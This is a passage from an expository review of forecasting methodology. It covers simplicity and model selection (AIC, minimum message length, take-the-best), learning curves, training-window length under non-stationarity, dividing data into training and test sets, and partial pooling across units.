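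Fatollahi and Alishahi show that Bayesian reasoning can deal with the copied equation. If nobody had a reason to consider that exact equation, its prior probability is zero, and no data can raise a probability of zero. Forster and Sober pointed out a different difficulty for Bayesians. Every straight line is a parabola with no curvature, so the family of parabolas can never be less probable than the family of straight lines. This makes it hard to explain why a scientist should ever prefer the smaller family.

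Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006), in *Bayes not Bust!*, defend another Bayesian method, minimum message length. It compares theories by the length of a two-part message that conveys the data. The first part states a theory, including its parameter values, and the second encodes the data on the assumption that the theory is true. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A more complex theory shortens the encoding of the data but takes longer to state. Copying fitted coefficients into the theory does not shorten the message, because the message still has to state them.

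Dowe and colleagues argue that minimum message length works better than AIC, citing simulations in which Wallace (1997) fitted polynomials to ten slightly noisy points from a trigonometric function. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared prediction error was almost 100 times higher with AIC than with minimum message length. AIC led to the highest available degree, 8, in 154 repetitions, compared with 10 repetitions for minimum message length.

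That is a weak test because AIC assumes a large sample. Corrected AIC, which adjusts for small samples, cannot be applied to polynomials of degree 7 or 8 with ten points. A comparison by Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2004), which forecast series from their own past values, is more informative because it included corrected AIC. In every case, minimum message length had the lowest prediction error and uncorrected AIC the highest. But minimum message length requires the forecaster to choose prior distributions, which takes some judgement.

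Another of their examples, closer to panel data, has two measurements for each of many units, and each unit has its own level. The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance approaches half the true value as the number of units grows, because each unit's estimated level is the midpoint of its two measurements.

If each unit has two measurements with a noise variance of 1, a unit's own average has an in-sample error of 0.5 and an out-of-sample error of 1.5. It therefore forecasts better than a common average when the variance of the true levels exceeds 0.5. AIC favours separate averages once that variance exceeds 0.36. Corrected AIC favours them only above 2.7, largely because it also penalises the underestimated noise. Adding more units with two measurements each would not fix either criterion.

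#### Norton's view and the no-free-lunch result

Norton accepts AIC but denies that it supports any general principle of simplicity. The derivation of AIC assumes facts about the process that produced the data, not that the world is simple, and the penalty that people read as a reward for simplicity follows from those facts. Norton therefore treats simplicity as a stand-in for background facts. He uses the trick with fixed parameters as evidence, since AIC cannot distinguish a model that really is simple from one built to look simple.

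One of Norton's examples is a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. A theory that the arrival times repeat every three days fits perfectly, but most people would choose "roughly 12:00" because they know that small delays vary from day to day and have no reason to expect a cycle. If they learned that three drivers took turns on the route, the cycle would become much more plausible, though no simpler.

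Norton also holds that AIC should be understood as a method for finding the true process, not just for predicting well. That is hard to reconcile with the ten-predictor example, in which the ten-predictor model is true but the two-predictor model forecasts better from 20 cases. Dowe and colleagues treat prediction and finding the truth as separate goals. In their example, a cold front has a 40 percent chance of arriving early. If it does, tomorrow's maximum will be 20°C; otherwise it will be 30°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 26°C, although the maximum will almost certainly not be 26°C.

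The no-free-lunch result, which Brighton and Gigerenzer credit to Wolpert (1996), is that any two forecasting methods are equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. This is a more general reason to doubt that simplicity guarantees accuracy. For example, there are 16 possible patterns of rises and falls over four years. Whatever happened in the first three years, one of the two matching patterns continues with a rise and the other with a fall. If all 16 patterns have equal weight, every rule for forecasting year 4 is therefore right half the time, however simple or complex.

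Some methods work better than others in practice because real forecasting problems are not an equal mixture of all possible patterns. A method can have this advantage only if its assumptions match the problem. In the unemployment example, which of two equally simple baselines forecast better depended on whether the regions had fixed levels.

### Studies in which simple rules won

Brighton and Gigerenzer think that researchers often neglect simple models because they worry about bias and pay too little attention to variance. They call this tendency the "bias bias". One symptom is the belief that more information and more computation always improve accuracy. The psychologist Robyn Dawes encountered this belief in the 1970s, when distinguished colleagues said that his results were impossible. He had found that a linear model could predict better if every predictor had a weight of 1 or −1 instead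 of a fitted weight.

One of Brighton and Gigerenzer's examples is the customer study in the previous section, in which a simple cutoff rule matched or beat a complex model, Pareto/NBD, in all three businesses. Another comes from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), who compared 15 ways of dividing money among funds in seven investment problems. The simplest was to put an equal amount in each fund, which requires no estimation. The other 14 were optimising models that chose each month's portfolio using returns from the previous ten years.

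Equal weights ranked first on certainty-equivalent return, which is the risk-free return an investor would consider as good as holding the portfolio. They ranked second on turnover, the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. No model had consistently better returns than equal weights.

The optimising models require many estimates. The classic version needs the average return and variance of each fund and the covariance of each pair. For ten funds, that means estimating 65 quantities from 120 months of returns. Equal weights are probably wrong for almost any set of funds, but they have no estimation variance because they don't depend on the data.

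Examples like these could be exceptions, so a count of all such comparisons would be more convincing. Green and Armstrong (2015) attempted one in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. Across the 25 papers with usable figures, the complex methods' errors were on average 27 percent larger than the simple methods' errors.

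Green and Armstrong searched the internet by keyword, followed references and wrote to researchers. They say that they looked especially for evidence in favour of complexity. They also sent drafts to email lists and asked for contrary studies. However, several choices make the count less persuasive than it looks:

- *The definition of simple.* Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. When readers suggested studies in which more variables helped, these mostly did not qualify.
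- *The classification of methods.* The authors judged for themselves which methods were simple. They count averaging several forecasts as simple, whereas Brighton and Gigerenzer describe it as adding complexity to reduce variance.
- *The treatment of ties.* The 81 comparisons include those in which the two methods were about equally accurate.
- *The sources.* The review introduced a journal issue about simplicity and included papers from that issue. It also cites the customer study, so it is not entirely separate evidence.

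They describe their own assessments as crude and the review as not comprehensive.

The advantage of simple methods also seems to vary. In the review's figures for the M competitions, in which researchers forecast the same large sets of series, the best simple methods had percentage errors 34 percent lower than the complex ones in the first competition (1982), 27 percent lower in the second (1993) and about 1 percent lower in the third (2000). Green and Armstrong suggest that later contestants had learned to use simple methods and entered fewer bad complex ones. If they are right, the 27 percent average depends on which complex methods people chose to test.

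Some of the winning simple methods also included useful structure, such as seasonal adjustment. In the first competition, this adjustment reduced the average error for 68 monthly economic series from 23.0 to 17.7 percent. Seasonal adjustment requires estimating several numbers, but it counts as simple here because it is easy to understand. The evidence supports simple methods that capture the main patterns more strongly than it supports methods that leave those patterns out. The review predates the large pre-trained models covered in a later section.

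### Why counting parameters is not enough

AIC and BIC penalise only the number of parameters, which is an incomplete measure of flexibility. For example, the formulas *y* = *b* · ln(*x* + *a*) and *y* = *b* · *x*^*a* both have two parameters but fit different patterns. A nonlinear formula with one parameter can even reproduce almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant.

Brighton and Gigerenzer go further with an example in which even the form of the model is the same. The task was to judge which of two German cities has the larger population, using data on the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city was described by nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether it has an airport, a university or a football team in the top division.

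One method, called take-the-best, works as follows:

1. For each cue, take the training pairs in which only one city has the feature, and calculate how often the cue picks the larger city. This share is the cue's validity.
2. Put the cues in order of validity.
3. For a new pair, go down the list until a cue distinguishes the two cities, and choose the city that this cue favours. If no cue distinguishes them, guess.

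The greedy variant differs only in how it orders the cues. After choosing the first cue, it recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided, and repeats this after each further choice. Both methods produce an ordered list of cues with a direction for each, so they have the same form and the same number of parameters.

The greedy variant of take-the-best provably fits the training data better than take-the-best itself, because it accounts for overlap between the cues. Brighton and Gigerenzer tested both methods on the cities outside the training sample and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Take-the-best was more accurate at nearly all sample sizes. AIC would have favoured the greedy variant, because it fits better and both methods would have the same penalty.

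The greedy variant calculates each successive validity from fewer pairs, so its ordering depends more on which cities happen to be in the sample. Ten training cities give only 45 pairs to begin with. Take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues and calculates every validity from all the pairs, which probably makes its ordering more stable.

Take-the-best also beat logistic regression, decision trees, a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method at nearly all sample sizes. However, some of these methods were not tested in strong versions. The nearest-neighbour method used only the most similar past case, which Green and Armstrong suggest is why it did badly.

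The greedy variant can also be clearly more accurate than take-the-best, as it was in an artificial dataset that Brighton and Gigerenzer built. The dataset has six cues, and each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. The second cue is right in about 75 percent of all the pairs it distinguishes, but in every such pair that the first cue leaves undecided. Looking only at the undecided pairs, as the greedy variant does, therefore makes the right order easier to find. In another artificial dataset, with 32 cues that were never wrong, take-the-best was more accurate. Variance explained the difference between the methods in both datasets, and bias hardly mattered.

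A method's variance depends on the data, how many parameters the method has and how it estimates them. Forecasters can reduce variance by using fewer parameters, ignoring overlaps between predictors, fixing weights in advance or averaging several forecasts.

### A recent reassessment

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reviews when scientists should prefer simple models. It distinguishes models that can fit few patterns from models that have few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. The two kinds of simplicity often go together, since adding a variable to a regression usually lets it fit more patterns. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, is an exception because it has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions.

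A simple model improves predictions when reliable knowledge supports its restrictions and worsens them when the restrictions are wrong. If most new drugs have no effect, it is sensible to start by assuming that an untested drug has none. Aspirin has many known effects on the body, so a model that allows for several side effects may predict better than one that assumes none. Wrong restrictions can also create false patterns. For example, some simple models of brain activity show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly.

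This position is close to Norton's, because the value of a simple model comes from what people know about the subject. In the unemployment example, it makes sense to leave out a predictor if earlier research in other countries found that it had little effect.

Dubova and colleagues also question whether small, noisy datasets always call for simple models. One alternative is to combine many models, as climate scientists do when they average forecasts from different research groups. Another is to use models with far more parameters than observations, which can sometimes predict well.

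Another option is to fit a complex model first and then use it to build a simpler one. Psychologists fitted a complex machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment, then used the patterns it found to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. Ten years of data from each of twelve regions is far too little for this, unless the complex model can learn from other data first.

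## How much data to train on

In the ten-predictor example, the two-predictor model forecast better than the true model with fewer than 91 training cases, and worse with more. The choice between a simple and a complex model therefore depends on how quickly each model's error falls as the training data grow. A forecaster with a fixed dataset must also decide how to divide it between training and testing.

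### Learning curves

A learning curve plots out-of-sample error against the number of training observations. The formulas for the ten-predictor example give these curves:

| Training cases | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictors | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Ten predictors | 1.53 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Each curve falls towards a floor of 1.10 for two predictors and 1.00 for ten. The floor is the noise plus the squared bias, and more data of the same kind cannot lower it. The height above the floor is the variance, which roughly halves each time the number of cases doubles.

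A learning curve helps a forecaster tell whether a model is too simple or has too little data, which a single test error does not show. If the curve is nearly flat at the full size of the dataset, more cases of the same kind would hardly help, and the forecaster needs better predictors or a more flexible model. If it is still falling steeply, more data or a simpler model would help.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2026), in *SPARK*, give an example with real data. They predicted the quality ratings of 4,898 white wines from chemical measurements such as acidity and residual sugar. They trained several methods on 25, 50 and 75 percent of the wines and averaged the test errors over 100 repetitions:

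| Method | 1,224 wines | 2,449 wines | 3,673 wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a penalty (LASSO) | 0.575 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| Support vector regression | 0.581 | 0.518 | 0.482 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.447 |
| Random forest | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.387 |

The linear model improved little when trained on more than the first quarter of the wines. Support vector regression, which can follow curved relationships, was slightly less accurate than the linear model at that size but clearly more accurate with twice as many wines. The random forest, an average of many decision trees, was the most accurate at every size and was still improving at the largest.

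### Short and long time series

In 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared statistical and machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the third M competition. The statistical methods were consistently more accurate, and most of the machine-learning methods were no more accurate than a forecast that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, suspected that the series were too short for the more flexible methods. The longest had 144 observations, or 12 years of monthly data. To test this, they collected 90 series of at least 1,000 observations from fields such as healthcare, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000.

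Cerqueira and colleagues trained ten methods on the first 18 observations of each of 90 series and forecast the 19th. Then they added the 19th to the training data, forecast the 20th, and continued this way to the end of the series. Five of the methods were statistical, such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives older ones less weight. The other five were machine-learning methods, such as random forests, which predicted each value from the ten before it. At each training length, the researchers ranked the methods by their error on each series and averaged the ranks across the series.

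For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better on short training sets, including those of up to 144 observations, while the machine-learning methods ranked better on longer ones. The 2018 result therefore held only for short series.

For forecasts of the next 18 values, the statistical methods again did better on short series, but the machine-learning methods only matched them as the series grew. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that longer horizons may require more data. Another possible reason is that they forecast recursively, one step at a time.

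The differences between the methods were small. With ten methods, the average rank is 5.5. Averaged over all training lengths, the one-step ranks ranged from 5.11 for a rule-based regression to 6.28 for the seasonal no-change forecast. ARIMA, a standard statistical model that combines past values and past errors, was second at one step with 5.26 and first at 18 steps with 4.77. The division into two groups is also loose, since one of the machine-learning methods was a linear regression with a penalty.

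The point at which machine learning overtook the statistical methods is specific to these methods and series, but it is still a useful rough guide because a region with ten yearly values is far below it. Models that have already learned from other series are a different case, covered in a later section.

### Estimating a trend from a few changes

With only ten yearly values, even one parameter can be hard to estimate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this problem with the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They took the logarithm of each cost, so that a yearly change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10 percent. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

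next year's log cost = this year's log cost + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the noise is independent from year to year with a standard deviation of *K*. To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. The estimated drift is the average of the last *m* yearly changes, which equals the latest value minus the value *m* years earlier, divided by *m*.

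The forecast error has two sources:

- *Future shocks.* There are τ of them, each with a variance of *K*², and they add up to a variance of τ*K*².
- *The estimated drift.* An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²*K*²/*m*.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

expected squared error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

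The table gives this error as a multiple of *K*²:

| Horizon in years | Drift known exactly | *m* = 20 | *m* = 9 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 64 | 100 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record used to estimate the drift, error in that estimate adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

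The alternative is to forecast no change, which means assuming that the drift is zero. This forecast misses by τμ on average, so its expected squared error is *K*²τ + μ²τ². Both forecasts face the same future shocks, so estimating the drift is better when *K*²/*m* is less than μ², or

*m* > (*K*/μ)²

The threshold does not depend on the forecast horizon. If *K* is 0.15 and μ is 0.05 in size, it is (0.15/0.05)² = 9 changes, or ten years of data. With a shorter record, the no-change forecast has a lower expected error, even though the cost is falling by about 5 percent a year. As with weak predictors, estimating the trend reduces the expected error only if the trend is larger than its standard error, which here is *K*/√*m*.

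The threshold varies a lot between technologies. Farmer and Lafond's full-record estimates for solar panels are a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15, so three changes are enough. For primary aluminium, the drift is −0.02 and *K* is 0.08, so it takes about 16 changes. For crude oil, the drift is 0.01 and *K* is 0.07, so it would take about 49, and they had only 23 years of data. These figures are rough because the drifts are estimates.

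A forecaster can also use just part of the estimated drift. At the threshold, using half of it halves the error caused by the drift, compared with using all or none of it. This is an example of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a simple value to reduce its variance.

#### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, or making forecasts as if from a past date and comparing them with what happened next. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast the later years in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the estimated *K* so that they could combine errors from technologies with different amounts of noise.

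The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to a positive correlation between successive changes, meaning that a year of fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Shocks then cancel out less, both in the future and in the average used to estimate the drift. With an added parameter for this correlation, set to 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at horizons up to 20 years. With that value, the threshold in the example rises from 9 changes to about 17 at long horizons.

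Farmer and Lafond used one correlation parameter for all technologies. They knew that the true values probably differ, but the records were too short to estimate them separately, and they describe the choice as a bias-variance trade-off. They picked 0.63 because it matched the hindcast errors. Their estimates for individual technologies suggested only about 0.25, which predicts errors that are too small, so the higher value may also compensate for other faults in the model.

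Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels to estimate a chance of about 5 percent that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. If their formula left out the correlation, it would give about 1 percent.

They also varied the length of the record used for the estimate, setting *m* to 4, 8, 12 and 16. Errors fell with each increase, roughly as expected if each technology's drift and noise stay constant. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test a larger *m*.

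The selection probably makes these results look somewhat too good. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each full record, including years that the hindcasts treated as unknown, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would keep falling.

### When older data make forecasts worse

A longer record helps as long as the process stays the same. To see what happens when it changes, suppose that the level of unemployment in each region is no longer fixed. Every year it takes an independent random step with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.3 points), in addition to the yearly shocks and remainders. A forecaster predicts next year's rate with the region's average over the most recent years:

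| Years in the average | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 4.10 | 2.82 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.59 | 2.82 | 3.43 |

An average over the last eight years forecasts best. A 20-year average does no better than a 3-year average, because the older values describe a level that the region has since left. If the yearly steps in the region's level had a variance of only 0.01, the best average would cover about 25 years.

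Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, a paper first posted in 2025, study this problem together with the choice of model. They prove an upper limit on a model's error above the noise. Apart from constants, the limit is the sum of three terms:

- *Misspecification* is the error that the best model of the chosen type would still make. It is smaller for more complex types.
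- *Statistical uncertainty* comes from estimating the model on limited data. It grows with complexity and shrinks as the training window gets longer.
- *Non-stationarity* is the largest difference between current conditions and those in any period of the training window. It can only grow as the window gets longer.

A complex model needs a long training window to reduce its statistical uncertainty, so it also learns from older conditions that may no longer hold. A simple model can forecast better because it needs only recent data.

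In an example from Capponi and colleagues, the slope of a relationship changes at a constant rate, and a linear model misses a small curve in the relationship. If the rate quadruples, the best window halves for the linear model and shrinks to about 44 percent of its length for a flexible model. The flexible model is better only if the slope changes slowly enough. The fastest rate at which it is still better is proportional to the fifth power of the curve's size, so halving the curve lowers that rate by a factor of 32. These results come from the upper limit and ignore constants, so they show how the best choice shifts but not how many years of data to use.

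They also compared three models of the returns on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016: a linear model trained on the latest 64 months, a random forest trained on the same 64 months, and a random forest trained on all the data since 1987. In each of the three recessions, the linear model beat the full-history forest in more than half the industries. The 64-month forest also beat the full-history forest in at least half the industries in several other years.

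Capponi and colleagues then built a procedure that chooses the model and the window together, based on the candidates' recent performance. Its squared error was 4.9 percent lower than that of always forecasting zero, a reduction 14 percent larger than that of the best method with a fixed window. In the 1990 recession, the procedure reduced the error by 2.7 percent, while the medium and long windows did worse than forecasting zero. Its advantage over the best long window was much smaller in 2001 (12.5 against 11.7 percent) and in 2008 (4.1 against 3.9 percent), and three recessions are few to judge from.

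These results are compatible with Farmer and Lafond's finding that the longest records were best if rates of technological progress change more slowly than the forces that drive stock returns. The amount of data also differs, since Capponi and colleagues trained on daily returns and their short window of 64 months contains about 1,300 trading days per industry. Someone with ten yearly values usually cannot drop half of them, and has too few to estimate how fast the process is changing. They have to choose the window mostly from knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that the statistical office changed how it measures unemployment.

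### Dividing a fixed dataset

Suppose a forecaster has 120 cases from the ten-predictor example and must choose between the two models. The table gives each model's expected error after training on different shares of the data. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between their test errors for a single split, with the remaining cases as test data.

| Training share | Training cases | Two predictors | Ten predictors | Standard error of the difference |
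|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 1.139 | 1.204 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 72 | 1.132 | 1.164 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 84 | 1.127 | 1.137 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 96 | 1.124 | 1.118 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 108 | 1.121 | 1.103 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 120 | 1.119 | 1.092 | no test data |

When trained on half the data, the two-predictor model has the lower error, at 1.14 against 1.20. When trained on 80 percent, the ten-predictor model is slightly better. Forecasters normally refit the chosen model on all the data, and with all 120 cases the ten-predictor model is better, at 1.09 against 1.12. Testing with half the data therefore tends to pick the wrong model, because it compares the models on fewer cases than the final model will be trained on.

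This is an argument for a large training share, but a large training share leaves a small test set. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of a test error is roughly

error × √(2 / number of test cases)

For an error of 1.12, the standard error is 0.20 with 60 test cases, 0.32 with 24 and 0.46 with 12. Comparing two models on the same test cases removes some of this uncertainty because the same noise affects both, so the standard errors in the table are smaller.

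The standard errors are larger than the expected differences between the models. With 80 percent of the data used for training, the expected difference is 0.006 and its standard error is 0.19, so a single split would pick either model with nearly equal probability. With half the data, the test would pick the two-predictor model in roughly two splits out of three. The expected difference at full size is 0.027, and the test would need about 4,000 cases for that to be twice its standard error.

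The test can be even less precise than the formula suggests when the data come from several units that share shocks. In the original unemployment data, holding back the last two years gives 24 test cases, one for each of the 12 regions in each year, but the regions share each year's shock. The standard error of the test error is therefore about 56 percent of the error, compared with 29 percent for 24 independent cases. The test set contains about as much information as six independent cases.

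With only 120 cases, it makes sense to train on most of the data, perhaps 80 or 90 percent, and to average the results over many different splits. Averaging makes the result depend less on which cases happened to be in the test set, but every split reuses the same 120 cases. If the average difference between models is still small, there is not enough data to choose between them, and prior knowledge about the predictors is a better guide.

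### The best share in theory

The best share of data to train on depends on what the split is for. Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, looked for the split that brings the test error as close as possible to the noise variance, which is the error of a perfect model.

Training on too little data makes the fitted model worse than a perfect one, so the test error is too high on average, while testing on too little makes the test error imprecise. Dubbs proves that, in large datasets, the best number of training cases grows in proportion to the two-thirds power of the total, and that it hardly depends on how strongly ridge regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The best training share therefore shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With ten predictors, it is about 19 percent of 12,000 cases and about 4.5 percent of 1.2 million.

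The formula is an approximation for large datasets and is inaccurate for 120 cases. For ordinary least squares with ten predictors and normally distributed data, an exact calculation with the same criterion gives 74 training cases, or 62 percent of the total.

This criterion rewards accurate measurement of the noise, not accurate forecasts. A forecaster could use it to learn how predictable the outcome is, but it would be a poor guide for choosing between the two models above, because 74 training cases would favour the two-predictor model.

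Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, consider a different purpose, which is to give each forecast an interval that contains the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Split conformal prediction does this in three steps:

1. Fit a model to the training part of the data.
2. Calculate the absolute size of its errors on the remaining cases, the calibration part.
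3. Find the value that about 90 percent of these errors do not exceed, and add and subtract it from each new forecast.

If the cases are interchangeable, as they are when drawn independently from the same process, the interval contains a new outcome at least 90 percent of the time, whatever the model. With 24 calibration cases, the half-width of the interval is the second largest error, so it depends heavily on the few largest errors. Training on more of the data makes the model more accurate but leaves fewer cases for calibration, which makes the width less reliable.

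Das and colleagues derive the split that makes the interval shortest on average. For linear regression, the two parts should grow in proportion to each other, and in simulations with 100 to 2,000 cases, parts of about equal size gave the shortest intervals. Flexible models learn more slowly, so they need a larger training share. With 2,000 cases, the best training share was about 90 percent for both neural networks and kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar cases. It was lower in small samples, at about 75 percent for kernel regression with 300 cases and about 60 percent for neural networks with 100 cases.

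For flexible models, the best share thus rises with the size of the dataset, while in Dubbs's analysis it falls. Like Dubbs, Das and colleagues assume independent cases, so neither result applies directly to several regions observed over the same years. Das and colleagues use theory only to find how the best share changes with the size of the dataset. To find the share itself, they try several splits on small subsets and extrapolate to the full size. They conclude that the common equal split is not generally optimal.

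### Testing at several shares

A forecaster can also use several training shares to learn about a model. Liu and colleagues propose doing this at 25, 50 and 75 percent. With their method, the forecaster trains a model on one part of the data, calculates its errors on the rest, and tests whether the predictors can still explain some of those errors. If they can, the model has missed something. The combination of results indicates how fast the model learns:

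| Training shares at which the test finds a remaining pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| None | The model approaches the true relationship quickly |
| 25% only | It approaches it moderately quickly |
| 25% and 50% | It approaches it slowly |
| All three | It does not reach it |

In the wine data, the test found remaining patterns for the linear model at all three shares. This agrees with its flat learning curve, since the model was too simple to improve with more wines. For support vector regression and boosted trees, the test typically found a clear pattern only at 25 percent.

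The random forest had the lowest error at every training share, but the test still found a pattern in its errors at 75 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the forest predicts well where there are many similar wines and is biased for unusual ones. A model can therefore fail this test and still forecast better than the available alternatives.

The interpretation is also weaker in small datasets, because a larger training share improves the model but leaves fewer cases in which to detect a pattern. With 120 cases, a training share of 75 percent leaves 30 for the test. If no pattern appears in those 30, the model may have learned the relationship, or there may be too few cases to show what it missed. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the test on different splits and combining the results, because a single split can be unreliable.

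### Why not to choose the share with the best test score

Some applied studies try several training shares and recommend the one with the best test score. Hu, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Sampling Strategy Benchmark for Machine-Learning-Based Seismic Liquefaction Prediction*, where they predicted whether sandy soil would liquefy, or lose its strength and behave like a fluid, during an earthquake. They trained seven models on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of 250 historical cases. All seven models were most accurate at 80 percent, so the researchers declared that share optimal.

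The final model should be refitted on all 250 cases, so the training share used in testing does not carry over to it. For a reasonable model and independent cases, expected accuracy rises with the amount of training data. If measured accuracy peaks at an 80 percent training share and falls at 90 percent, the fall is therefore more likely to come from the particular test cases than from the models. A 90 percent share leaves only 25 cases for testing. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 6 percentage points on 25 cases, compared with about 4 points on the 50 cases that an 80 percent share leaves.

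The agreement between the seven models is weaker evidence than it looks. If the models are tested on the same cases, an unusually easy test set raises all their scores. Reporting the best of several uncertain scores also overstates accuracy on average, even if the share of data used for training makes no difference. When the true accuracies are similar, the highest score tends to come from a small test set, because scores on small test sets vary the most.

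Hu and colleagues had also compared five ways of choosing the test cases and kept the one with the best scores, which spread similar cases evenly between the training and test data. The worst scores came from keeping cases from the same region together, although that test is probably closer to predicting liquefaction in a new region.

Their experiment with training set size is more useful. Average accuracy rose unevenly as the training set grew from 40 to 200 cases, and levelled off between 200 and 280 in an enlarged dataset. The random forest was 31 percent more accurate at its best size up to 200 than at its worst, while a nearest-neighbour method gained only 2 percent.

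To compare training sizes fairly, a forecaster should keep the test cases fixed and change only the number of training cases, then repeat this with other test cases. The resulting learning curve shows whether more data would help. The forecaster should choose the training share for the final model comparison before seeing any test scores.

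## Fitting each unit separately or all units together

Ten yearly values are often too few to estimate even one trend, and a forecaster cannot collect more years on demand. The records of the other 11 regions are the obvious place to look for more data. There are three ways to use them:

- *Separate models* fit one set of parameters for each unit.
- A *pooled model* fits one set of parameters for all units.
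- *Partially pooled models* fit parameters for each unit but pull them towards the common values.

Separate fits have high variance, because each uses only one short record. A pooled fit has low variance but is biased for every unit that differs from the average. Partial pooling falls between the two and can have a lower expected error than either.

### Mixing a unit's own average with the overall average

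Suppose each unit has its own fixed level. The levels vary across units with a variance of 1 around an average that the forecaster knows. Each observation is the unit's level plus independent noise with a variance of 4. The forecaster wants to estimate one unit's level from *n* observations.

The unit's own average has an expected squared error of 4/*n*, all of it variance. The overall average ignores the unit's data and misses by the unit's distance from it, so its squared error averages 1 across units, all of it squared bias. A mixture gives a weight of *w* to the unit's own average and 1 − *w* to the overall average. The noise in a unit's observations is unrelated to its true level, so the two errors are independent, and the mixture's expected squared error is

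*w*² × 4/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × 1

This is smallest when *w* = *n*/(*n* + 4), which gives an error of 4/(*n* + 4):

| Observations per unit | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's own average | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Overall average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best weight on the unit's own average | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Best mixture | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.059 |

With four observations of a unit, the unit's own average and the average across all units each have an error of 1, and mixing them half and half cuts the error to 0.5. With 16 observations, the unit's own average has an error of 0.25, and mixing in the overall average only lowers it to 0.2.

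The general formula for the weight, which Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, trace to insurance mathematics, is

*w* = *n*/(*n* + κ), where κ = noise variance / variance between units

κ is the number of observations at which a unit's own average deserves the same weight as the overall average. It is large when the data are noisy or the units are alike.

These errors are only in estimating the unit's level. In a forecast of the next observation, that observation's noise adds 4 to each error. With four observations per unit, the mixture lowers the forecast error by 10 percent, from 5 to 4.5. With 16, it lowers the error by about 1 percent, from 4.25 to 4.20.

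In the unemployment example, partial pooling would barely improve the estimates of the regions' levels. The levels have a variance of 4 and the yearly remainders a variance of 1. Shared shocks don't count here because they move every region's average equally. κ is therefore 1/4, and a region's own ten-year average gets a weight of 98 percent. The expected squared error for year 11 would fall from 2.200 to 2.198. Partial pooling could matter much more for a quantity that differs little between regions and is hard to estimate from ten years of data, such as how fast unemployment returns to its usual level after a shock.

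### Estimating the weight

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate κ from the same short records. A common method has four steps:

1. Estimate the noise variance from the scatter of each unit's observations around that unit's own average.
2. Calculate the variance of the unit averages.
3. Subtract the noise variance divided by *n*, because the averages differ partly by chance. In the example with four observations, the averages have an expected variance of 2, of which 1 is noise.
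4. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

If the estimated variation between units is zero, each unit's own data gets zero weight and every unit gets the overall average. Bai and Chu give an approximation for how often this happens by chance. In the example, with four observations per unit and a known noise variance, an exact calculation gives a rate of about 10 percent of samples with 12 units and 32 percent with four units. It is therefore hard to learn how much units differ when there are few of them, even if each has many observations per parameter.

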